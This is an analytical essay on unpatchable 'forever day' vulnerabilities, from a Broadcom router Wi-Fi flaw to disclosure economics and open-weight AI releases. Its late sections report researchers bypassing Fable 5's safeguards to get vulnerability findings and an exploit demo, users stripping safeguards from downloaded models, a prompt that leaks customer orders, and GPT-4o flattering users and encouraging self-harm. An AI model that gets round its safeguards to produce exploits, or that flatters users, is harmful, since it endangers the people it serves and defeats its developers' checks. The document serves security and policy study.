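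Kaiser is the only source for Broadcom's side. Cybernews asked the company for comment, but its article *Secret Broadcom chip flaw lets nearby hackers take over millions of routers* includes no reply from Broadcom. In late October, TechRadar still knew of no public advisory. Outsiders therefore cannot check what Broadcom told manufacturers, or whether those manufacturers ignored a clear warning.

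On July 29 Kaiser sent a report to Proximus, tried to reach Orange and VOO, and gave his material to Belgium's national cybersecurity center so it could contact providers that did not respond. Proximus asked for the full report and later held a call with him. Orange never answered, although its head of information security began following him on LinkedIn in August. On October 15 none of the affected devices had the patch.

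Kaiser thought a shorter deadline would be unfair to the providers, and that vendors and providers had abused longer ones in the past, producing only partial mitigations after nine months or more. But the providers had only 79 days from when he contacted them. That is tight for testing new software on a Linux router, and far too short to replace hundreds of thousands of eCos routers. The deadline could not lead to a repair for the eCos routers, but it could give a provider time to turn off WPS from its own systems and order new equipment.

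### A vulnerability without a number

Broadcom also declined to request a CVE identifier, saying the software was obsolete and outside its support window. Several hundred organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, issue these identifiers. Many, including Broadcom, are vendors that issue them for their own products. On August 4, Kaiser took the case to CERT/CC, which closed it the same day because Broadcom was a numbering authority and had refused.

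CERT/CC's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) warned of a flaw in the WPS standard itself that let an attacker guess the PIN in two halves. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution and offered workarounds. It could have done much the same for Kaiser's flaw, whether or not the flaw had been assigned a number.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, calls the missing CVE identifier the most consequential detail of the case. Without one, the flaw cannot enter the KEV catalog, so CISA could not set federal agencies a deadline even if attacks began. Krell adds that the purchasing process puts no pressure on providers to act and that scanning companies have nothing to write a detection rule against. The claim about scanning is overstated, because Kaiser released a script that recognizes affected routers over Wi-Fi and a rule that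 finds the faulty code in firmware files, and a scanning company could build on either. But a hospital's security team usually works from a list of CVE identifiers, and this flaw has only the name "WPSplinter", which Kaiser coined.

Obsolescence is a poor reason to refuse a flaw a CVE identifier, since the CVE catalog has a tag for products that were already unsupported when someone reported the flaw. ZeroPath's *Linksys MR9600 CVE-2026-6992 OS Command Injection via JNAP Smart Connect Handler* (2026) reports that a flaw in the Linksys MR9600 router received an identifier in 2026, although the router had reached end of life in December 2023. Linksys had not responded to the report, and a complete exploit was public. Faulty code shared by many brands is not a good reason for refusal either. GCVE's *CVE-2019-19494* (2020) covers an earlier flaw in Broadcom-based cable modems from several makers,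 including a version of the Netgear CG3700, which is also on Kaiser's new list.

Letting vendors assign the numbers that identify vulnerabilities can make sense, because vendors know which products share code and a single issuer avoids duplicates. It works less well when the vendor no longer wants reports about the product. Broadcom does act on flaws in software it still supports. When Black Duck, a software security company, found that an attacker could disable an ASUS router's wireless network, ASUS traced the fault to Broadcom's software and Broadcom supplied a patch.

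Kaiser thinks Broadcom's silence is probably why so many manufacturers did not fix the flaw. An earlier case gives this some support. The firmware analysis company ONEKEY found flaws in another part of Broadcom's software. Broadcom seemed to have patched them as early as 2011, but Cisco and Linksys were still releasing devices with the same flaws years later.

Public identifiers do not guarantee a better outcome. In 2021 Kaiser found flaws in software from Realtek, another maker of router chips. The flaws received four CVE identifiers, and Realtek prepared fixes, as ONEKEY reported. Owners and manufacturers could look them up, but attackers were quicker, and a botnet descended from Mirai was exploiting one of the flaws within days of publication.

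### What the providers did next

Orange had not answered Kaiser in Belgium, but it was fixing routers in Spain within days of his talk. Xataka's *Movistar y Orange aclaran qué debes hacer si tienes un router afectado* reports that Orange had begun sending updates to its Livebox routers automatically, and that Telefónica was running tests with its suppliers. Both companies said they knew of no attack on their customers. Orange did not say exactly when it started work, so it may have begun before the talk.

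Kaiser also traveled around Paris listening to the signals that routers broadcast. Clubic's *Faille Wi-Fi critique* reports that he classed Orange's Livebox 5 and a model from SFR as unpatched, while Orange's Livebox 6 and the latest router from Bouygues Telecom had the fix. The sample was small and from one city, and the same model can come in several versions, but the results show that some manufacturers had fixed the flaw without waiting for an identifier.

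Owners can do little themselves. Changing the Wi-Fi password doesn't help because the attack does not need it, and turning off WPS in the router's settings may leave the vulnerable code running. According to Clubic, the surest protection is to switch off the router's Wi-Fi completely and connect everything by cable. A provider has more control. The Australian company Telstra dealt with a different WPS flaw by turning WPS off remotely on its customers' devices, according to Fullysec's *Vulnerability report*. In January 2026, the researcher's own device still ran the vulnerable firmware, but an attacker could no longer use WPS.

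### Windows XP and the late patches

"No path to a fix" can mean that nobody is willing to write one. A missing length check is usually a small repair, and Broadcom had already attempted one in 2018. The eCos chips may be too limited to run hostapd, but that does not explain why nobody could correct the old program.

A maker can choose to keep writing patches after it ends general support for a product. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014, after more than twelve years, but continued to write patches for large customers who paid for them, while everyone else's systems went unpatched. The British government spent about £5.5 million on a year of this support.

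On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm began spreading around the world through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed in supported versions two months earlier. Within a day, Microsoft released a patch to everyone for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, calling the move "highly unusual". It released more XP patches in June because it feared attacks by governments. In May 2019 it patched XP again for BlueKeep, a flaw in the feature that lets people control a computer remotely. It did so before any known attack because it thought a worm could spread through the flaw as WannaCry had. Criminals later used BlueKeep to install programs that mine cryptocurrency, but no worm appeared. The patch may have helped, though writing a reliable exploit also proved difficult.

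Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the National Health Service (NHS) machines infected by WannaCry ran Windows 7. A patch had been available since March, but the hospitals had not installed it. Accounts of the attack often focus on Windows XP. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, says that XP machines contributed to the damage in the NHS, but they accounted for only a small part of it.

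### How often "dead" versions get a fix

Vendors of business software often patch versions they have stopped supporting. In *The Backport Myth*, Bissett (2026) tried to list exploited flaws that vendors had never fixed in expired versions. Bissett matched the KEV catalog against the support dates of more than 500 products, which gave 624 pairs of a flaw and a product, and then checked about 98 of the pairs by hand against the vendors' advisories. A pair stayed on the list only if the vendor acknowledged that an expired version was vulnerable and had not fixed it. About 88 percent of the checked pairs failed, most often because the vendor had patched the old version.

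The figure may not hold more widely, because the 98 pairs are not a random sample. They were the ones that looked most likely to be unpatched, so the share with fixes might be higher among the rest. But Bissett also rejected pairs where only paying customers could get the fix, or where the vendor's advisory did not mention old versions. Adobe's advisories for ColdFusion, a program for building websites, never list expired versions, so a vulnerable expired version could not make the list. The KEV catalog covers flaws that attackers have used, which vendors have the most reason to fix. A flaw with no CVE identifier, like Broadcom's, could not have been in the sample. Bissett's site refers readers to companies that sell extended support, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the finding that vendors often patch for free does not obviously help that business.

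The remaining pairs came from vendors with strict cutoffs, makers of network appliances, and open-source projects that fix only their newest release. Policies also change. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, released fixes for its most famous flaws for expired versions, but within two years it was telling owners to "migrate to a fixed release". In 2024, Broadcom wrote "No Patch Planned" in its advisory for one flaw in ESXi 7.0, server software it had acquired with VMware. General support for that version did not end until more than a year later.

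### Routers under attack

Makers of home routers are much less generous. In early 2025, attackers were exploiting flaws in old Zyxel routers that the company no longer supported, and Zyxel told owners to replace the routers. Cisco took the same position on a flaw that ONEKEY had found in several of its small-business routers, making the flaw another forever day.

For *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) collected firmware for 566 routers and cameras from eight vendors and ran it on ordinary computers, which is far cheaper than buying the devices. They tried 54 known exploits on every version. At least one exploit worked on 312 of the devices, and 290 of those were vulnerable to an exploit that no public report had linked to that device.

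Of 53 cases in which vendors had acknowledged a flaw but not fixed it, 39 involved devices past end of life. A search engine for internet-connected equipment found about 1.88 million vulnerable devices past end of life and about 60,800 that were still supported. These totals are uncertain because emulated firmware can crash for reasons unrelated to the exploit, and when the researchers rechecked 60 of the previously unreported cases, 13 were wrong. Such searches also miss most home routers, so the true number of exposed devices could be much larger.

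Support dates can look arbitrary. D-Link stopped supporting the American version of its DIR-825 router in 2015 but still supported the Indian version ten years later. Devices that are still supported may also go unpatched. Help Net Security's *Many networking devices are still vulnerable to pixie dust attack* describes a test of 24 devices for a WPS flaw disclosed in 2014. Only four ever received a fix, which took about nine years, and most of the others were still supported.

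Ignoring flaws in old models can also harm owners of newer ones. Tay and colleagues found that 13 of the 41 exploits that worked on at least one expired device also worked on a device still in support. An expired ASUS router and a supported one contained nearly identical vulnerable code, but the public report named only the expired one. A vendor that dismisses a report because the product is old may leave the same flaw in a product it still sells.

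Someone other than the maker can sometimes fix the problem. In 2020 Kaiser told VOO that anyone nearby could work out the default Wi-Fi passwords of its Netgear CG3700B modems. About 180,000 modems were at risk. Netgear considered the modem end of life and would not change the firmware, so VOO solved the problem by changing the modems' configuration, according to Data News' *Security-onderzoeker vindt ernstig beveiligingsprobleem in VOO-modems*. VOO kept the CG3700 in service, and Kaiser listed it again in 2026.

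### What the US government requires of itself

In February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported "edge devices", meaning the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect a network to the outside. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, gives agencies three months to report which devices on a CISA list they have, a year to remove those whose support has ended, 18 months to remove any others, and two years to set up a process for continuously finding such devices.

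An agency has to remove a router its maker no longer supports whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it, so the rule applies even without a CVE identifier. This avoids the problem with the June directive on urgent flaws, which does not specify what to do when no patch exists. The concern behind the rule is well founded, since attackers got into a federal agency in 2023 through an outdated copy of ColdFusion.

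But the directive relies on vendors to say when support ends. Tay and colleagues found that some publish a central list, some bury the date on a product's own page and some give none. The directive also covers only agencies that can buy replacements. A household that rents its router has to wait for the provider, and may not know that its model is no longer supported.

### When finding flaws becomes cheap

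Abandoned products used to have some protection because few experts would spend months on them, though some did so for sport. The DistrictCon conference runs a contest for exploits against abandoned devices, and Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes the firm's entries. The firm found three ways to take over an old Netgear router from the local network and one way to take over a discontinued Bitdefender security device.

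Kaiser's research suggests that this protection is disappearing. He says the work took less than a week with AI and would have taken him months without it. Cybernews reports that he used OpenAI's Codex agent, and Clubic gives the cost as 103 euros. Kaiser had worked on the same family of modems for years, so his experience doesn't show what a beginner could do, but an experienced attacker could expect to save a similar amount of time.

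Lee, who works for Cisco's security research group Talos, expects AI to keep finding flaws in systems that nobody can easily patch, but gives no count. The evidence that exploits keep appearing after support ends is stronger. Tay and colleagues found 467 combinations of device and working exploit, and in 328 of them the exploit came out after the device's end of life. The rate of new discoveries slowed only after three or four years. Faster research could lengthen that period by making it worthwhile to examine old products that would not justify months of work.

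Three remedies are available, and each suits some products better than others.

**Filtering.** Lee recommends listing old systems and isolating them behind a firewall that can block traffic matching known attacks. Cisco sells such firewalls. ICS-CERT gave WebWare's owners similar advice in 2012. Filtering suits hospital scanners and factory machines because their connections are predictable. It does not stop attacks on the Broadcom flaw, which reach the router directly by radio.

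**New maintainers.** The Slovenian company ACROS Security sells small patches for versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, and volunteers maintain OpenWrt, a replacement operating system for many routers. AI might also reduce the work by helping maintainers adapt a fix from one version to another. Cable modems are harder to maintain this way because they normally accept only signed firmware sent by the provider, so a volunteer could write a working fix for one of VOO's modems and have no way to install it.

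A company that no longer wants to maintain a product could publish its source code so that others can maintain it. Google did this in January 2025 with the software for the discontinued Pebble smartwatch, but had to leave out parts it had no right to publish, including most of the Bluetooth code. A router maker would have the same difficulty with Broadcom's Wi-Fi software. Published code also helps people who are looking for flaws. Kaiser dates the Broadcom bug to 2010 from a copy of the file in a public collection of ASUS router code, where both attackers and anyone willing to fix the bug could have read it for years.

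## Models of when disclosure helps, applied to flaws without a patch

Publishing a flaw, like publishing source code, can help both attackers and defenders. Lawyers, economists and security researchers have tried to work out when publication helps defenders more. Most of their models include a patch, so their conclusions can change when there isn't one.

### What attackers and defenders learn

Peter Swire, an American law professor, began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compared how much attackers learn that they would not have found anyway with how much defenders gain from learning about the flaw and how to fix it. This gives four cases:

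| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model ranks these gains as high or low without measuring them. The model's most useful idea is that secrecy protects best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can easily try again and learn each time. Attackers can do this with firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers. They can also do it with memory chips, which is why the hidden Rowhammer defenses did not stay hidden.

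Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, objected to treating computer security like physical security. People notice when someone steals a chair, Aitel wrote, but may not know that someone has hacked them. The objection matters for a flaw like checkm8, which leaves no trace, because attackers can learn from each attempt without the owners learning anything.

Swire's case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defenses and spreads those defenses to other users. Without a patch, better design helps only future buyers, and defenses spread only as each owner adopts them. Swire concluded that disclosure is most useful when there are many separate users, no way to warn only the friendly ones and no authority that can make them act. Small water utilities fit that description well. But many owners won't act when no authority can make them, which limits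 what publication achieves under the same conditions that favor it.

### Rescorla's condition

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether reporting flaws reduced break-ins at all. In this paper, which first circulated in 2004, the finder of a new flaw can report it or say nothing. If the finder reports it, the vendor publishes the flaw and a patch together, and attackers break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Rescorla calls the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there are two possible outcomes. Perhaps nobody finds the flaw again, and it costs nothing. Or, with probability p_r, someone hostile finds it and exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until defenders notice and the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected losses only if

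p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation costs a quarter as much as public exploitation, for example, the chance of rediscovery must be above 80 percent.

To estimate that chance, Rescorla used ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities, to see whether people found fewer flaws in software as it aged. If the supply of flaws were running out, each remaining one would be more likely to turn up. He found only very weak evidence of this. Even if someone eventually finds every flaw, a future loss counts for less than one today. In his main calculation, with discount rates of 3 to 12 percent a year, discovery by attackers had to be 12 to 52 percent more costly than discovery by an honest researcher for reporting to be worthwhile, which he thought unlikely.

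Rescorla's argument covers routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He said research into new classes of vulnerability might well be worthwhile, so the argument does not count against publishing the first papers on Spectre or Rowhammer. He also left out the pressure that disclosure might put on vendors to write safer software, for which he found no good evidence.

Rescorla assumed that the patch arrives with the disclosure. Without one, the number of vulnerable machines falls only as owners isolate or replace them, so C_pub is larger. If it triples in the example above while C_priv stays the same, the chance of rediscovery needed to justify disclosure rises from 80 to 92 percent. That seems to strengthen the case for silence, but C_priv can also be larger, because secret exploitation can last longer when owners have no way to detect it. Rescorla also assumed that the number of vulnerable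 machines would be the same whenever the flaw came out. In practice, each year of silence leaves fewer machines to attack if the product is discontinued, but can leave more if it is still on sale.

### Deadlines for a vendor that cannot patch

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should wait before publishing a flaw. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to release the patch later than is best for society. A shorter deadline pushes it to work faster. There is good evidence that publication speeds up patching. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

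But this evidence concerns flaws that a vendor can patch. A deadline may still get an unwilling vendor to patch, but not one that is unable to, as Apple was with checkm8.

Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves with a workaround, which is closer to the situation of people whose equipment has a forever day. The coordinator can then publish sooner. However, workarounds can sometimes increase society's total losses, because users who have them increase the losses of those who don't. A factory with its own security staff can isolate a controller within a week of publication, but a town that relies on a contractor may not be able to.

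Two other economic models also treat disclosure as part of releasing an update. *Network Security* notes that the update protects only the customers who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers work out the flaw. Without an update, only owners who mitigate the flaw get any protection. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily find new flaws. This reasoning partly carries over to flaws without a patch, since the more easily attackers can find a flaw themselves, the less they are hindered by keeping it secret.

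### How much attacks increase

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured attacks on software vulnerabilities before and after the vulnerabilities became public. They took malicious files known to exploit particular vulnerabilities and searched Symantec's records from 11 million computers for earlier appearances of those files. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

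The largest increases partly reflect low starting points, since most of the secret attacks reached only a few computers. Some later attacks probably failed because antivirus programs could recognize them once the flaw was public. The sample contains only flaws attackers already knew about, so it can't show what happens when a researcher publishes one that nobody else has found. Bilge and Dumitras explicitly excluded attacks on published flaws that had no patch.

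An earlier study by Browne and colleagues, which Rescorla cites, gives a more useful clue for deciding how much to publish. Break-ins were fairly rare while only a description of the flaw was available and rose sharply once attackers had a ready-made tool. The total number of break-ins grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure, so it was about twice as high after four months as after one. Rescorla did not know how much of that slowdown came from patching and how much from attackers losing interest, and only the latter would help owners of an unpatchable device.

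### How often someone else finds the same flaw

RAND, an American research institute, had rare access to more than 200 secret exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public or the exploit stopped working. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more, and serious flaws came to light no faster than minor ones. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found 0.87 percent of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. RAND's announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), suggested that disclosing a flaw might give only modest protection. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a government agency acting in good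 faith would seldom disclose one.

The main weakness of RAND's study is that it could count only rediscoveries that were made public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a set of slides by Ablon, one of the study's two authors, defines a collision as a flaw that someone else independently discovers and discloses. The figures therefore leave out any criminal group or foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet, which is what owners have to fear. BASIC, a security think tank, thought 5.7 percent too low for a similar reason. It also preferred the median life of 5.07 years to the average, and complained that some of the dates came from people's memories.

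Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in the same year that 15 to 20 percent of flaws were found again by someone else within a year. They studied bug reports for browsers, Android and the OpenSSL encryption library, which many researchers examine, so their figure may be too high for an obscure controller. Rescorla's critics had raised the issue of rediscovery in 2004, and one said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

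The annual rate matters more for long-lived equipment than for software that people replace every few years. If RAND's 14-year figure reflects a steady rate, someone else would find and disclose about half of all flaws within the twenty years that a controller can stay in service. Rockwell's key, the Switch flaw and Spectre each had more than one finder before publication. But these are famous cases, and a flaw that only one person found would be less likely to become famous.

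### Rediscovery with AI

Since 2026, developers of open-source software have reported that flaws are rediscovered much more often. In April, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on a security mailing list that developers should treat any flaw found with a large language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, added that several independent groups using such models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported by more than one person.

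These are developers' impressions of popular, public code, and a share of duplicate reports is not an annual rate. One small test suggests that finding a flaw depends heavily on the tools used. Eddie Zhang tried several on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before anything about the flaw was public. According to PentesterLab (2026), one autonomous AI tool had not found it after almost 12 hours, and the most advanced models found it only some of the time. A model running on a local computer found it every time when a simple program took the model through the code file by file, so an attacker may not need the best model.

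More discoveries have not yet led to a matching rise in attacks. The security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted research and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them. CyberScoop reports that this rate, 1.3 percent, is about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. The count mainly covers defenders' discoveries, though, because attackers who use AI to find a flaw are unlikely to publish how they did it.

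Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack on exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, and about 23 percent of those flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, according to Joos (2026). Bagnall points out that language models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. AI makes others more likely to find the flaw, which weakens the case for silence, but it also makes publication more dangerous.

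### A worked illustration

The following arithmetic does not come from any of these papers, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a share *r* of an unpatchable device's units leaves service each year, and attackers successfully attack a share *a* of those still in use. The average unit then has 1/*r* years left, so it can expect *a*/*r* attacks over the rest of its life. Publication changes the two rates to *a′* and *r′*, and a share *m* of owners mitigates the flaw completely. The expected number of attacks per device becomes

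*a′* × (1 − *m*) / *r′*

| | Attacked each year | Owners who mitigate | Retired each year | Attacks per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5% | none | 5% | 0.10 |
| Publication, many owners replace | 1.5% | 40% | 12% | 0.075 |
| Publication, few owners replace | 1.5% | 40% | 6% | 0.15 |

In both publication cases, attacks triple and 40 percent of owners protect themselves. The cases differ only in how quickly owners get rid of the device, but publication reduces the total in one and increases it in the other. The break-even rate is 9 percent a year. If nobody replaced a device early, more than two-thirds of owners would have to protect themselves for publication to reduce the total.

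If the rates are constant, the comparison between disclosure and secrecy is the same in any later year for the devices that remain. The best choice is therefore either to disclose once mitigations are ready or never to disclose. A deadline of several years makes sense only if something will change in the meantime, such as the launch of a new product.

The 0.5 percent in the first row is based on the assumption that some attackers already know about the flaw. If none do, keeping it secret does no harm until someone rediscovers it. If the rediscovery rate is RAND's 5.7 percent a year and 5 percent of devices are retired each year, just over half of today's devices would still be in use when that happened. With a rediscovery rate of 30 percent a year, the share would be 86 percent.

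The result can change if the flawed model is still on sale. Suppose the maker would sell it for five more years, each year adding units equal to 10 percent of those now in use. Silence would then lead to 0.15 attacks for every device now in use, because the number of devices open to attack would grow by half. If publication made the maker correct the model immediately, the total would also be 0.15 in the case where few owners replace their devices, so publication would no longer do any net harm. If the maker kept selling the flawed model after publication, the total in that case would be 0.225.

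A private report can lead to the same correction, as it did with the Switch, so future sales are a reason to publish only if the maker does nothing.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts attacks equally no matter when they happen. Even in the case where publication helps, attacks first rise from 0.5 to 0.9 percent of the original devices a year, and the running total stays higher than under silence for almost 25 years. With Rescorla's 3 percent discount rate, the discounted total is only slightly lower with publication than with silence, at 0.060 against 0.062. At a 12 percent rate, publication gives the higher total, 0.036 against 0.028.

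The formula also treats all victims alike. Disclosure raises the expected number of attacks from 0.10 to 0.30 for an owner who neither mitigates nor replaces the device early, even if the average falls. Attackers with a secret exploit tend to choose valuable targets, as Rescorla noted, so one attack on a power company with a secret exploit could do more harm than many attacks on home routers with a public one. The formula also leaves out the costs of new equipment and lost production, which for some owners would exceed the expected loss from an attack.

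The rate of attack under silence is the hardest number to find, because nobody reports successful secret attacks. If the true rate were 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, silence would lead to 0.20 attacks per device, and publication would help even if few owners replaced their devices. A researcher deciding whether to publish will rarely have the data to tell those two rates apart.

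## Released AI model weights: how far the comparison holds

The disclosure models cover publishing information about a product. The developer of an AI model can also publish the product itself, as files that anyone can download, copy and alter. The developer cannot repair those copies, so a flaw in them resembles a forever day. But the owner of a flawed controller or phone would usually welcome a repair, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it would not.

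### What people download

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. The developer sets them by training the model on a huge collection of examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has nearly 120 billion of them. A developer releases an open-weight model by putting its weights online, usually on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a model "open" withhold the training data and code. Users can then alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

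Someone with the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without contacting the developer again. The developer cannot see what they ask the model, correct their copy or switch it off. Özcan and colleagues write that such models come with "no undo button". *Public Safety*, part of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 report on open-weight models, likewise concludes that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed".

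People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. A license may forbid this, but licenses are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, for example, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

### Publishing a flaw and releasing the weights

A researcher who finds a flaw in a released model has to decide whether to publish the flaw. The developer had to decide earlier whether to release the weights, knowing that people would find flaws it could no longer repair. People debating openness often treat these as one decision, but someone can think the developer should not have released the model and still want its users to hear about the flaws now that it is out.

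How a researcher should disclose a flaw in an open-weight model depends largely on who is at risk. Suppose a shop uses the model to answer its customers, and the researcher finds wording that makes it reveal other people's orders. This is much like an ordinary vulnerability, because the shop needs to know and can filter the requests, cut off the model's access to the orders or switch to another model. If the wording instead makes the model answer a dangerous question it would normally refuse, publishing it gives attackers little, because they can already strip the safeguards from their own copies. The riskiest finding to publish may be that a model is much better at some harmful task than anyone had realized, since attackers would then know which model to download.

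A developer that withholds its model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot take them back once they are out. This favors waiting whenever further tests might change the decision, though researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime.

### A model that its maker could withdraw

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the updated one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have taken back the copies people had already downloaded.

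A more drastic case came in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic took its hosted model Claude Fable 5 offline for about 18 days. The immediate cause was a US export control directive, which the company received on June 12, three days after the model's release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, also attributes the shutdown to the restrictions on foreign access.

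The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary.

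Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic could put the classifier between the model and every user at once. It could also look for other attacks, because it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

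None of this would have been possible with released weights. The episode also shows a disadvantage of central control, since customers everywhere lost the model over a bypass that Anthropic considered narrow and minor. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such grounds. A hospital or newspaper that ran its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

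### Who can still act

After a release, several groups can still reduce the harm from a flaw, though none can reach every copy:

- **Hosting sites** can stop offering a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that this can slow the model's spread, although it cannot undo the release.
- **Companies that run the model** for customers can filter requests, watch for misuse and move to a safer version.
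- **The maker of the next version** can leave the flaw out. If the new model is also better, many honest users will switch to it.
- **People who guard the harmful step itself** can make the model less useful to an attacker. They include programmers who fix the software it could help to break into, banks that check unusual payments, and suppliers of dangerous materials.

Hugging Face offered more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, and Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites like it struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Many models are altered versions of others. Tracing which models came from which across the whole site would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and common alterations can erase the watermarks meant to identify a model's output.

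Companies that adapt a model for their own use can also introduce flaws. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and standard tests often did not detect the change. A company that has altered a model therefore needs to test it again, even if the original developer tested it carefully.

### The argument from computer security

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the weights of the larger versions. It feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It planned to release the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

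OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could build one anyway and that defenders needed something to study.

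Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these arguments applied to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch is usually quick to write and easy to distribute. But many harmful uses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognizing one another by voice.

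Their closest comparison was with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which are useful, and someone would have had to change the locks in every building by hand.

Software that detects AI-generated material may not make up for the lack of a patch. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector could be trained on many new examples. Detecting cloned voices might mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging some real ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count benefits outside security, such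 as scientific progress.

The comparison was between AI and software that someone can patch. AI differs less from equipment with a forever day, a vulnerability that will never be patched, because each owner has to isolate or replace the equipment separately. Defending against a cloned voice can work in much the same way. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before they send money. This is cheap and effective, but every other company has to adopt the rule for itself.

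Developers also argue that a rival will soon release something similar. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. This works well for setting a common rule, since otherwise every developer could use the others' releases to justify its own. It is less useful for predicting what one developer would achieve by holding back, which might be a delay of a few months.

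### What openness gives to safety research

Releasing weights also has considerable security benefits. Universities and nonprofits that cannot afford to train a large model can examine one in detail, alter it and test defenses. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims without asking permission. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers study a model close to the best available. NTIA adds that companies can use open models to defend their networks without sending sensitive data to another firm.

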